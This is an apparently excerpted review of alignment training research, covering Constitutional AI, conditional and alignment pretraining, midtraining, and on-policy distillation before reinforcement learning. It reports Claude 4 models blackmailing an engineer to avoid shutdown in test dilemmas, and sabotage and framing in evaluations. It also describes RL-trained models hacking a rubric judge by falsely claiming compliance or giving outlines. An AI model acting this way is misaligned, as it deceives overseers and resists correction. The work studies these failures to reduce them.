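After the supervised stage alone, the Constitutional AI model was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. It was also more harmless than the RLHF model trained only for helpfulness, but less harmless than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and less helpful than either RLHF model. A large part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which made the model significantly more harmless than both RLHF models without greatly reducing its helpfulness.

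The result is less clear as a comparison of AI and human labels. The crowdworkers who tested the models were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that evaded the question. The people who had earlier labelled the RLHF data had no such instruction, and their choices probably rewarded evasion. The model trained on their labels was therefore at a disadvantage in the test.

No experiment in the paper isolates the saving from the supervised stage. As the table shows, the Constitutional AI run differs from the RLHF runs in both its starting point and its labels. A proper test would also run reinforcement learning from the pretrained model, using the same reward model trained on AI labels, and count how many rollouts each run needed to reach the same level of harmlessness.

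One remark in the paper suggests that preparation before reinforcement learning may matter little. Anthropic's earlier assistants had first gone through context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it always had a long prompt of instructions in front of it. Bai and colleagues dropped that step because they saw little benefit from it compared with reinforcement learning. Context distillation may be a weaker preparation than training on revisions. Still, they did not measure whether the supervised stage shortens reinforcement learning, though they gave that as a reason for the design.

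### Teaching the reasons

More than three years later, Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which examines much more closely what such preparation should contain. The paper studies a failure in the Claude 4 models. When testers put them in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

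Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame the misbehavior on a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Given an unfamiliar kind of task, the model relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including AIs in science fiction. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

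Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, in which the assistant never took the unethical option, helped surprisingly little. The researchers then sampled new transcripts with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully and act transparently, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant made the same choices in the new transcripts but tended to explain the ethics behind them, and training on these transcripts produced a much larger improvement.

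In the best dataset, the user faced a dilemma, rather than the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The rates below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
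| Dilemmas, good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, good choices with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data needed one twenty-eighth as many tokens as the largest set of dilemmas. The most important step in producing it was a later version of the 2022 revision step. Claude read each finished conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, which is now a detailed statement of how it should behave and why, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that rewrite, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, barely better than with no additional training. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote this data and was trained on it, so the improvement did not come from imitating a stronger model.

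Three million tokens is a small amount of training, but the method took more work than that. The total excludes the drafts that Claude rewrote and the many other datasets the researchers built and tested before finding this one.

They also trained a base model, before it learned to hold conversations, on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This training came after the main pretraining run, whereas other methods add preference signals during pretraining itself.

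### Do the gains survive reinforcement learning?

A warm start is of little use if reinforcement learning erases it, so Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model to test whether it lasts. They gave one version only generic fine-tuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and code. They first trained the other three on constitution documents, then gave one the same generic fine-tuning, one high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, and one examples of answers to questions about its values. They then trained all four for harmlessness with reinforcement learning.

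The prepared models kept their advantage on the dilemma tests, questions about the constitution and a broader automated audit. The baseline also improved, which suggests that reinforcement learning had not caused the original failure. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the preparation interacts positively with reinforcement learning and produces a better final model.

This is stronger evidence for pre-alignment than anything in the 2022 paper, because the comparison includes a model without the documents. But it concerns quality more than cost. A prepared model that finishes ahead probably passed the baseline's final score earlier in training, and a developer content with that score could have stopped then. Stopping early would reduce the total cost only if it saved more than was spent generating the documents and training on them. The reinforcement learning also targeted harmlessness,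 so the preparation and the reward pushed the model in the same direction. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

They also made the reinforcement learning itself more effective. They took simple conversations containing harmful requests and, without changing the user's messages, added more varied system prompts and definitions of tools the task didn't need. The model improved noticeably faster on the dilemma tests when training included some of these modified conversations.

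### Where preparation fails to carry over

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic team gave a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post sets out the team's research priorities rather than reporting an experiment, but it draws on investigations of real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and attempts to conceal disallowed actions.

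The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found narrow generalisation when they trained on dilemmas resembling the test. That training reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits, so it mostly made the problem harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Training on the advice data gave better audit results, but Kutasov and colleagues selected that data from many attempts, partly because its effects generalised. Lindsey's description may therefore be closer to what a developer should expect from a first attempt.

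More searching can find training methods that generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had a score to improve because public benchmarks already measure these failures, but developers have no such score for a failure that nobody has thought to test.

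Narrow generalisation limits how much a warm start can reduce the need for on-policy feedback. In the earlier example, pre-alignment raised the frequency of a preferred behaviour from once in 200 samples to once in 5. If that increase occurs only in conversation, the developer still needs about 200 samples to see the behaviour once when the model is using tools. A developer who tested only conversations would not see this difference and would plan far too few rollouts.

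## Putting preferences into pretraining

Constitutional AI starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned to imitate the insults, leaked phone numbers and bad code in its training text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced preferences earlier, during pretraining.

The goal was to train a model that learns from bad text without writing it by default. Deleting the bad text would have left the model less to learn from, and earlier work had found that heavy filtering makes models less capable.

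### Good and bad tokens

Their most successful method is called conditional training. An automatic scorer, which plays the part of the reward model, first gives every sentence in the corpus a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the developer puts a special token meaning "good" in front of the sentence, and otherwise one meaning "bad". Here is an invented passage from a baking forum, with the tokens written as italic words:

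> *good* Let the dough rise for an hour before you shape it. *bad* Anyone who skips this step is a moron. *good* Then bake it for forty minutes.

Pretraining then continues as usual. The model learns to predict the whole sequence, tags included, by maximising

$$\log \pi(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, \ldots, c_n, x_n)$$

where x_i is a sentence and c_i is its tag. The rude sentence still teaches the model about English and baking, but as something that follows the bad token.

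The researchers generate text afterwards by starting the model from the good token. For prose, they also set the probability of both tokens to zero from then on, so the model can't tag its next sentence as bad and then write one to match. For code, they block only the bad token, let the model write a good token before each line, and delete the good tokens at the end.

Bayes' rule shows how much this can improve coverage. If a model has learned the tagged text perfectly, then for any sentence x that the scorer would call good,

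$$\pi(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{\pi(x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

where P(good) is the share of sentences tagged good. The researchers chose a strict threshold, and only about the safest 5% of sentences counted as good, so the token could make each of them about 20 times as likely.

The gain for a behaviour depends on how closely the tag matches it. In the earlier example, a model admitted uncertainty in 0.5% of its answers. If the scorer tagged exactly those answers as good, starting from the good token would raise the rate to 100%. If it tagged a broader 5% that included them, the rate would reach only 10%.

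The unwanted behaviour stays in the model, which tends to write toxic text when it starts from the bad token. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes the same weakness in a recent, related method that ties risky advice to an invented token. Putting that token in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) sharply increased misaligned behaviour in every model trained this way.

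### Three tasks and five objectives

Korbak and colleagues trained each of their models on 3.32 billion tokens. The models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The three tasks were avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python that follows the official style guide.

Despite the paper's title, existing automated tools supplied all the feedback, and people's judgements entered only through those tools. Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic. Scrubadub, which combines fixed patterns with software that recognises names, counted items of personal information. Pycodestyle, a code checker, counted style violations.

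The researchers compared five ways of using the scores with ordinary pretraining, which imitates all text equally.

| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Learns it after a bad token | Best overall trade-off |
| Filtering | Drops documents with low average scores and repeats the rest | Low rates of bad output, but the largest loss of capability on two tasks |
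| Unlikelihood training | Makes each of its tokens less probable | Large improvement on toxicity, small on the other tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight, in proportion to exp(R/β) | Slight improvement, significant loss of capability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight if it scores below a learned estimate | Much the same |

With ordinary pretraining, the average toxicity score of 4,096 samples was 0.0141. Conditional training cut it more than tenfold, to 0.0011, and the score was still falling when training ended. The conditionally trained model matched the ordinary one on general language tests but did worse on a programming test.

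The same scorers tagged the corpus and graded the samples, so their errors could make the results look better than they were. If Detoxify missed politely worded abuse in the corpus, that abuse would get the good token, and similar abuse in the samples would pass the final test. Over-optimisation is still less of a worry than in reinforcement learning, because training only teaches the model to imitate existing text and doesn't search for answers that exploit the scorer's errors.

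Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts to provoke bad output and refine them over ten rounds. On toxicity and personal information, conditional training kept the scores as much as ten times lower than ordinary pretraining. But the scores were still rising in the last round, so a more persistent attacker would probably have raised them further.

### Feedback throughout or only at the end

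Developers usually pretrain on everything and correct the model later. To imitate this, the researchers took ordinary models after 50% or 90% of pretraining and used feedback only for the remaining tokens. On personal information, where lower scores are better, conditional training scored 0.0013 when used from the start, 0.0018 when used for the second half, and 0.0023 when used for the last tenth. Starting early also had a large advantage on toxicity.

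Korbak and colleagues conclude that learning good behaviour from the start works better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. That may be true, but the model given feedback from the start also saw twice as much tagged text as one of the fine-tuned models and ten times as much as the other, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Adding new tokens to a trained model also made it temporarily worse, for about the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, or roughly a third of the shorter run. Even so, real developers usually devote far less than a tenth of training to fine-tuning, so in that respect the comparison favoured fine-tuning.

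The fine-tuning was supervised. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because it gave worse results than supervised fine-tuning. The paper therefore shows that early feedback works better than late feedback of the same kind, but it doesn't show how early feedback compares with a well-tuned RLHF run.

### Scoring once, training many times

The sentences in a corpus don't depend on the model, so a developer can score them once and reuse the scores in every later run. In these experiments, one set of toxicity scores could serve all five objectives and every learning rate the researchers tried. In RLHF, by contrast, each run produces new answers that a person or a model has to score.

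The objection is that tagging a whole corpus and training a model from scratch costs far more than fine-tuning. Tagging certainly takes more calls to the scorer. At 25 tokens per sentence, a corpus of 3.32 billion tokens has about 130 million sentences to score, while the modest reinforcement learning run described earlier needed scores for 51,200 answers.

In reply, Korbak and colleagues point out that the scorer can be much smaller than the model being trained, and that compressing it reduces the compute needed even further. They also note that Google tagged only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data and still got good results on toxicity.

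As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and scoring takes about two. If the scorer has n parameters and the model has N, one pass of scoring therefore takes about n/(3N) as much compute as one training run.

| Scorer | Model in training | Scoring as a share of one run | As a share of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 124 million | 33% | 3.3% |
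| 124 million | 6.9 billion | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 7 billion | 1.7 billion | 137% | 14% |

The first row is close to the 2023 toxicity experiment, in which the scorer was as large as the model. The second row supports the authors' reply, as long as a small scorer can recognise the preference. A small scorer can spot an insult, but it probably can't judge whether an admission of uncertainty is appropriate.

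The last row uses sizes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. It combined scores from a light classifier, trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, with scores from a 7-billion-parameter language model. If the 7-billion-parameter model read the whole corpus, scoring took more computation than training. The labels were cheap, since even at the human price of $1 each, 10,000 would have cost $10,000.

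Their method also updates conditional training. It inserts a warning token at random points in harmful passages, and during generation it drops a continuation if the model predicts that token next. Together with rewritten web pages and examples of refusals, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) have since reused the annotated and rewritten datasets from *Safety Pretraining*, as expected. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, they trained new models that started using the datasets at different points. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models started using them after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the least safe trained only on safe text and never used them. Starting earlier did not reduce average performance on capability tests. The study needed several pretraining runs but no new annotation of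 the corpus.

Reuse doesn't reduce the cost of training from scratch, which is the other half of the objection. A developer who is going to pretrain a model anyway pays extra only for scoring. But a developer who already has a model, or who changes the definition of "good" after training, would have to pretrain again to get the full effect.

Fixed text also can't show what the model gets wrong. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, deal with this by having a stronger model judge the current model's continuations during pretraining. The judge preferred the resulting model's text to text from ordinary continued pretraining up to 86.3% of the time. But this is on-policy feedback again, so it still requires generating and judging new text. In the safety experiments, the judge assessed each rollout five times for safety and five for quality. Early in training,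 when the model's continuations were poor, the method relied on original and rewritten text instead.

### Changing what the model learns about AI

A developer can also skip the tags and add text that describes the preferred behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model behaves better as an AI assistant if its pretraining text describes AIs behaving well.

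They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first learned from 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI by replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and film plots. In one model's synthetic documents, the AIs chose a harmful action, while in the other's, the AIs considered the harmful action but chose the safe one.

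The test had 4,174 questions, each with a safe and a harmful option. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers had written synthetic documents about 2,671 of the questions' scenarios and kept the other 1,503 out of training. The table gives the rate of harmful choices on the first group, before and after every model went through the same SFT and DPO. The middle column uses the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", and the last column uses a prompt that describes the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

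| Pretraining text | Before | After, plain prompt | After, harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| 1% about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| 1% about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The good examples also lowered the rate on scenarios kept out of training, from 40% to 6% before SFT and DPO, and from 39% to 10% after both stages with the plain prompt.

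The model pretrained on extra text about bad behaviour ended up better than the ordinary one. It is unclear why, but Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. When they added the same kind of text only near the end of pretraining, the model made harmful choices 47% of the time after SFT and DPO, so the timing of the text matters at least as much as its content.

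SFT and DPO may look weak partly because their safety examples covered misuse, such as toxic requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size that had fuller post-training and none of these documents, chose the harmful option 14% of the time with the plain prompt. That is close to the specially prepared model's 12%, so better conventional training may achieve much the same result.

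Average performance on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the good examples were added throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they were added only near the end. Most of the larger drop came from two tests of science questions and physical common sense. The researchers had the budget for only one run of each kind, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

They also found that a developer need not pretrain a new model from scratch. A finished base model trained on one billion more tokens, half of them about well-behaved AIs, did nearly as well after SFT and DPO as a model trained on ten times as many such documents throughout pretraining. A full pretraining run cost about $35,000 in computation. One billion tokens is about 0.2% of that run, so the extra training would cost roughly $60 at the same rate, not counting the cost of writing the documents.

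### Tests with reinforcement learning

Tice and colleagues did not follow their preparation with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, did so with a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained it on about 340 million tokens from the same dataset, then on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. (Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and post-training.)

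On the multiple-choice questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On realistic conversations and tasks with tools, good and bad examples led to about the same behaviour overall. In conversation, models trained on either kind of example did at least as well as a model trained on neither, possibly because both kinds made AI misbehaviour a more prominent topic, and that mattered more than which action the AI in the story chose.

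Later training can also override such preparation quite easily. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) taught a 110-billion-parameter model a fictional charter for assigning ships' crews to trade routes, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

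A separate experiment with a smaller model used the ambiguous examples for reinforcement learning instead of SFT. Without written reasoning, the advantage over a model that had never seen the charter shrank from 34% to 8%. The reward was equally compatible with both motives, so it did not favor the one the model had learned first.

### The labels nobody counted

Korbak et al. and Tice et al. both show that pretraining text can make preferred behaviour more common, but neither team measured how many on-policy labels this saves later. Korbak et al.'s 2023 experiments had no successful reinforcement learning stage, so there were no savings to count. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice et al. gave every model the same roughly 270,000 preference pairs, fixed in advance, so the results show how the models differed after equal feedback but not how much less feedback the better-prepared model would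 have needed.

OpenAI's researchers suggest that text about misaligned AI might help a model learn good behaviour from fewer reinforcement learning samples, but they did not test this. Comparing RLHF with and without the extra billion tokens would show whether it does. Preparing the two models would add little to the cost, since neither needs a new pretraining run.

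## On-policy distillation compared with supervised fine-tuning as preparation

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared three starting points for the same reinforcement learning: an ordinary instruction-tuned model, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers, and a model prepared by on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each next token. After reinforcement learning, the distilled models scored highest on every benchmark, and far fewer of their answers fooled the judge.

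### Rubrics, and why one score teaches slowly

The tasks were health and science questions, for which no program can check the answer. The judge worked from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt. In an example from HealthBench, the medical test mentioned earlier, a user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone. One criterion awards 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and another awards 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. A third deducts 5 if the answer doesn't recommend professional help should numbness or other warning signs appear. The judge decides yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is

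$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

where w_j is a criterion's weight and g_j is 1 if the judge marks it as met. On these three criteria alone, an answer with posture advice and the warning, but nothing about texting, scores 9/15, or 0.6. Without the warning it scores 4/15, or about 0.27.

Physicians do not have to write the rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on HealthBench prompts with several kinds of reward. The model scored 34.8% with human-written rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics that a language model wrote after seeing a reference answer. It scored 32.0% with rubrics generated without the reference answer, and 23.9% with a plain rating from 1 to 10.

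A rubric may contain ten decisions, but GRPO adds them up and applies one advantage to every token of the answer. If a 400-token answer scores below its group's average because it left out a warning, training makes all 400 tokens less likely, including its good advice about posture. Training can separate the useful parts from the harmful ones only over many answers.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares reinforcement learning to learning chess without a coach, when a player who loses doesn't find out which move was bad. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model as a teacher for the original. Distillation reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps and used an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute overall than reinforcement learning. However, the experiment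 measured only the compute needed to pass on what reinforcement learning had already discovered.

### A teacher that reads the student's own text

SFT also provides a signal at every token, but only on text that somebody else wrote, so it doesn't directly correct the model's own mistakes. In *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, Qiao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on household tasks in a text-based simulator. After SFT on a teacher's attempts, 10.1% of the model's actions were invalid commands that it had already tried in the same attempt, compared with 3.2% after on-policy distillation. When the researchers removed the teacher's signal only at these repeated errors, the first 20 steps of reinforcement learning produced a gain of 34.6 percentage points. The gain was 42.0 points when they instead removed the signal at about as many randomly chosen tokens.

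In Wang and colleagues' method, the student sees only the prompt x and writes an answer y. The teacher sees the prompt, the rubric r and the student's text so far. At every position, training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \sum_v \pi_T(v \mid x, r, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_T(v \mid x, r, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

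Here π_T is the teacher, π_θ is the student, and v runs over possible next tokens (in practice, the teacher's 256 most likely). The loss is the forward KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. Because the teacher has access to the rubric, it can give a higher probability to a warning about numbness where one would fit, and the student learns to include such warnings without being given a rubric.

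Suppose the student has generated "If your fingers go numb," and the teacher gives the next word a 70% chance of being "see" and a 30% chance of being "call". The student gives them 90% and 10%. The forward KL is 0.7·log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3·log(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15, and it reaches zero when the student also gives 70% and 30%. An SFT example contains only one next word. If that word is "see", the loss is −log π(see), which reaches zero only when the student gives "see" 100%. The student's probability for "see" is already higher than the teacher's, but SFT raises it further because a single target doesn't show that "call" was also a good choice.

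With enough examples, SFT would recover the 70/30 split, since about three in ten teacher answers that reached this point would continue with "call". But long answers soon diverge, so most points occur only once in the data, and SFT then trains on the same single continuation repeatedly. For HealthBench, the teacher wrote four answers to each of 4,500 prompts. In one set of runs, SFT at the default batch size went through those 18,000 answers almost ten times.

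### Three starting points

Besides HealthBench, Wang and colleagues used ResearchQA, which asks about scientific research, and RubricHub Science, which has scientific and technical questions. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and their teacher was a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. On HealthBench only, they also used an 8-billion-parameter Llama student with a 70-billion-parameter teacher. SFT and distillation used the same teachers, which had access to the rubrics in both cases. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged answers during reinforcement learning.

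For the final comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded answers to 500 held-out prompts per benchmark. It had to quote supporting text before giving credit for content, and a script checked the quotations. The table shows the scores it gave the 7-billion-parameter student.

| Training | HealthBench | ResearchQA | RubricHub Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.651 |
| SFT only | 0.513 | 0.598 | 0.682 |
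| Distillation only | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.705 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.607 | 0.721 | 0.815 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.829 |

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning scored highest in all seven combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead over SFT followed by reinforcement learning ranged from 0.014, in the last column of the table, to 0.108, for Llama on HealthBench. With Llama, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 0.526, lower than the 0.602 for reinforcement learning with no preparation.

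Distillation alone scored lower than reinforcement learning alone on all three benchmarks when the training judge graded the answers. The independent judge's scores partly differed, and on RubricHub Science they were higher for distillation with both Qwen students. Some of the gains from reinforcement learning may therefore reflect the training judge's preferences rather than better answers.

### Equal scores, unequal gains

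For the 3-billion-parameter student, SFT and distillation reached similar HealthBench scores before reinforcement learning, but the distilled model then improved substantially more. Reinforcement learning levelled off sooner when it started from later SFT checkpoints, while later distilled checkpoints kept improving. The clearest version of this comparison used test prompts that overlapped with the training data. On held-out prompts, the pattern remained for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and for Llama, but the best 3-billion-parameter runs from the two starting points ended at similar scores.

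In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that reinforcement learning can no longer reshape the model effectively. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. The longer training raised its test score slightly, from 15.2 to 15.8, so a developer choosing by score would have picked that version. But reinforcement learning then improved that version much less than the 2-pass one, and changed its weights less despite larger gradients. Averaging the over-trained weights with the original model's and resetting the neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions restored much of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

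*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warned against choosing a warm start by its SFT score. The reward during reinforcement learning can also mislead. In a small experiment with a customer-service benchmark, *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) found that SFT on an expert's solutions raised training reward compared with no preparation, but did not improve performance on held-out tasks. The researchers suspect that the model had learned patterns specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then amplified.

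Low entropy may be one cause of lost plasticity. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities. A 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.61, a 90/10 split 0.33, and complete certainty zero. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time, so GRPO has little to compare. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, entropy was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. Wang and colleagues also measured much lower entropy after SFT than after distillation, but they caution that higher entropy alone doesn't guarantee better performance or explain the difference in gains.

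Their attempt to raise the student's entropy supports that caution. They made the teacher's sampling more random when it wrote the SFT answers, which did increase entropy. But after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the training reward was 0.709, no better than the 0.711 for ordinary SFT and below the 0.776 for a distilled model. Entropy was still lower than after distillation, so the result doesn't rule out entropy as a cause. Picking the teacher's best answers for SFT didn't help much either. After 300 steps, models trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring halves of those answers had about the same score.

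In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reason to doubt that entropy is the full explanation. They prepared an 8-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and tested it on eight text benchmarks. The entropy column covers selected reasoning words.

| Starting point | Average before reinforcement learning | Average after | Entropy before |
|---|---|---|---|
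| Unprepared model | 36.5 | 51.9 | 0.97 |
| SFT | 37.8 | 47.5 | 0.24 |
| Distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 | 1.05 |

The unprepared and distilled models had similar entropy, but finished more than 7 points apart. They also started with similar chances of finding a correct answer to reinforce. Given 64 attempts at each prompt, the unprepared model found at least one for 80.4% of prompts and the distilled model for 80.0%. (This measure is pass@64, and reward@k is a similar measure for graded scores.) The distilled model's probabilities were closer to the teacher's, and Dong and colleagues suggest that this shifts the student toward better lines of reasoning while preserving alternatives.

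That fits poorly with the simple idea that a warm start works by making good answers more frequent. It doesn't contradict the theory of coverage, because two models with the same pass@64 can solve problems in very different ways. But it means a developer can't choose a warm start just by counting correct samples.

### Claims instead of answers

On RubricHub Science, reinforcement learning from the SFT model failed badly, and the training judge didn't detect it. One prompt asked for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The SFT-started model described what a derivation would contain, then claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. The distilled model wrote out actual formulas and received 0.648.

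Wang and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases that claimed correctness or compliance with the rubric. At step 600, they flagged 75.2% of the SFT-started model's answers and 1.7% of the distilled model's. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote evidence for each content criterion.

| Starting point at step 600 | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
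|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The inflated scores also wasted judge calls. In 41.2% of the SFT-started model's groups, all eight answers received full marks, so the rubric score could not be used to favor one answer over another in training.

The likely source is the SFT data, which the teacher wrote to satisfy the rubrics. It was given the criteria and their points, and its instructions were to maximise the total score without mentioning the rubric. Its answers may still have mixed some claims of compliance with real content. Wang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to copy these claims, and that reinforcement learning strengthened them when the judge wrongly counted them as evidence. The distillation teacher was also given the rubrics, but the student never had to reproduce one of that teacher's complete answers.

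The instruction to maximise the score can't be the only cause. In another run, the teacher was asked only to write a complete answer using the rubric, and the model that started from SFT then learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide an explanation and a numerical example, supplied neither, and scored 30 out of 30. By step 896, a rule for spotting outlines flagged 42.6% of its answers, and regrading cut its average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The comparison run that started from a distilled model changed only slightly.

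A search for known phrases can miss other tricks, and unflagged answers kept their original scores, so the distilled model could have had faults that nobody looked for. The final grading by GPT-4o-mini is a better check because it required evidence from every answer. The SFT-started 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.815 on RubricHub Science in that grading, so cheating on the scale seen at step 600 can't have affected the model that received that score.

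### Does the student have to write the text?

In this study, distillation differs from SFT in two main ways. It trains on the student's text instead of the teacher's, and it uses the teacher's full probabilities instead of single target words. No run trains on the teacher's saved answers with the teacher's full probabilities, so the results don't show which difference matters. The default batch size also differed, with 512 answers for distillation and 256 for SFT, and SFT repeated a fixed set of answers while distillation kept generating new ones. Reinforcement learning without preparation had no access to the larger teacher, so comparing the prepared models with it partly measures the benefit of having the teacher.

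Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the source of the training text and the direction of the KL divergence separately. They trained 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, always using the teacher's full probabilities. The best average accuracy was 72% after training on student-written text and 73% after training on teacher-written text. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every setting, but results with reverse KL, which weights tokens by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's, ranged from 35% to 72%.

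The earlier example shows why reverse KL can fail. If the student gives "call" a probability of 0.1% while the teacher gives it 30%, forward KL pushes the word's score up about 50 times as strongly as reverse KL does. Reverse KL has little effect on the scores of words the student almost never produces.

Training on student-written text helped Piskorz and colleagues' models with harder arithmetic problems. But after 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the best results came from models distilled on teacher-written text, although some of these had answered almost no problems correctly at the start.

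Dong and colleagues found the opposite with a larger model that also handles images. With forward KL and full teacher probabilities, student-written text led to an average score of 64.9 after reinforcement learning, compared with 59.2 for teacher-written text. Answer length may explain the disagreement. In Piskorz and colleagues' main tasks, teacher answers averaged 94 to 135 tokens, which gives a student little opportunity to reach situations missing from the teacher's answers. Their one experiment with longer answers, averaging 622 tokens, slightly favoured student-written text, though with only one run per setting. Student-written text probably helps with the long answers that rubrics grade, but a developer with saved teacher answers should test those first, because they can be reused in many training runs.

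### Counting the costs

HealthBench's rubrics contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and *Medmarks* (2026) reports that physicians wrote rubrics for each conversation. Writing rubrics at this scale is expensive, but a developer pays for them only once per prompt, and every method in Wang and colleagues' final comparison used rubrics.

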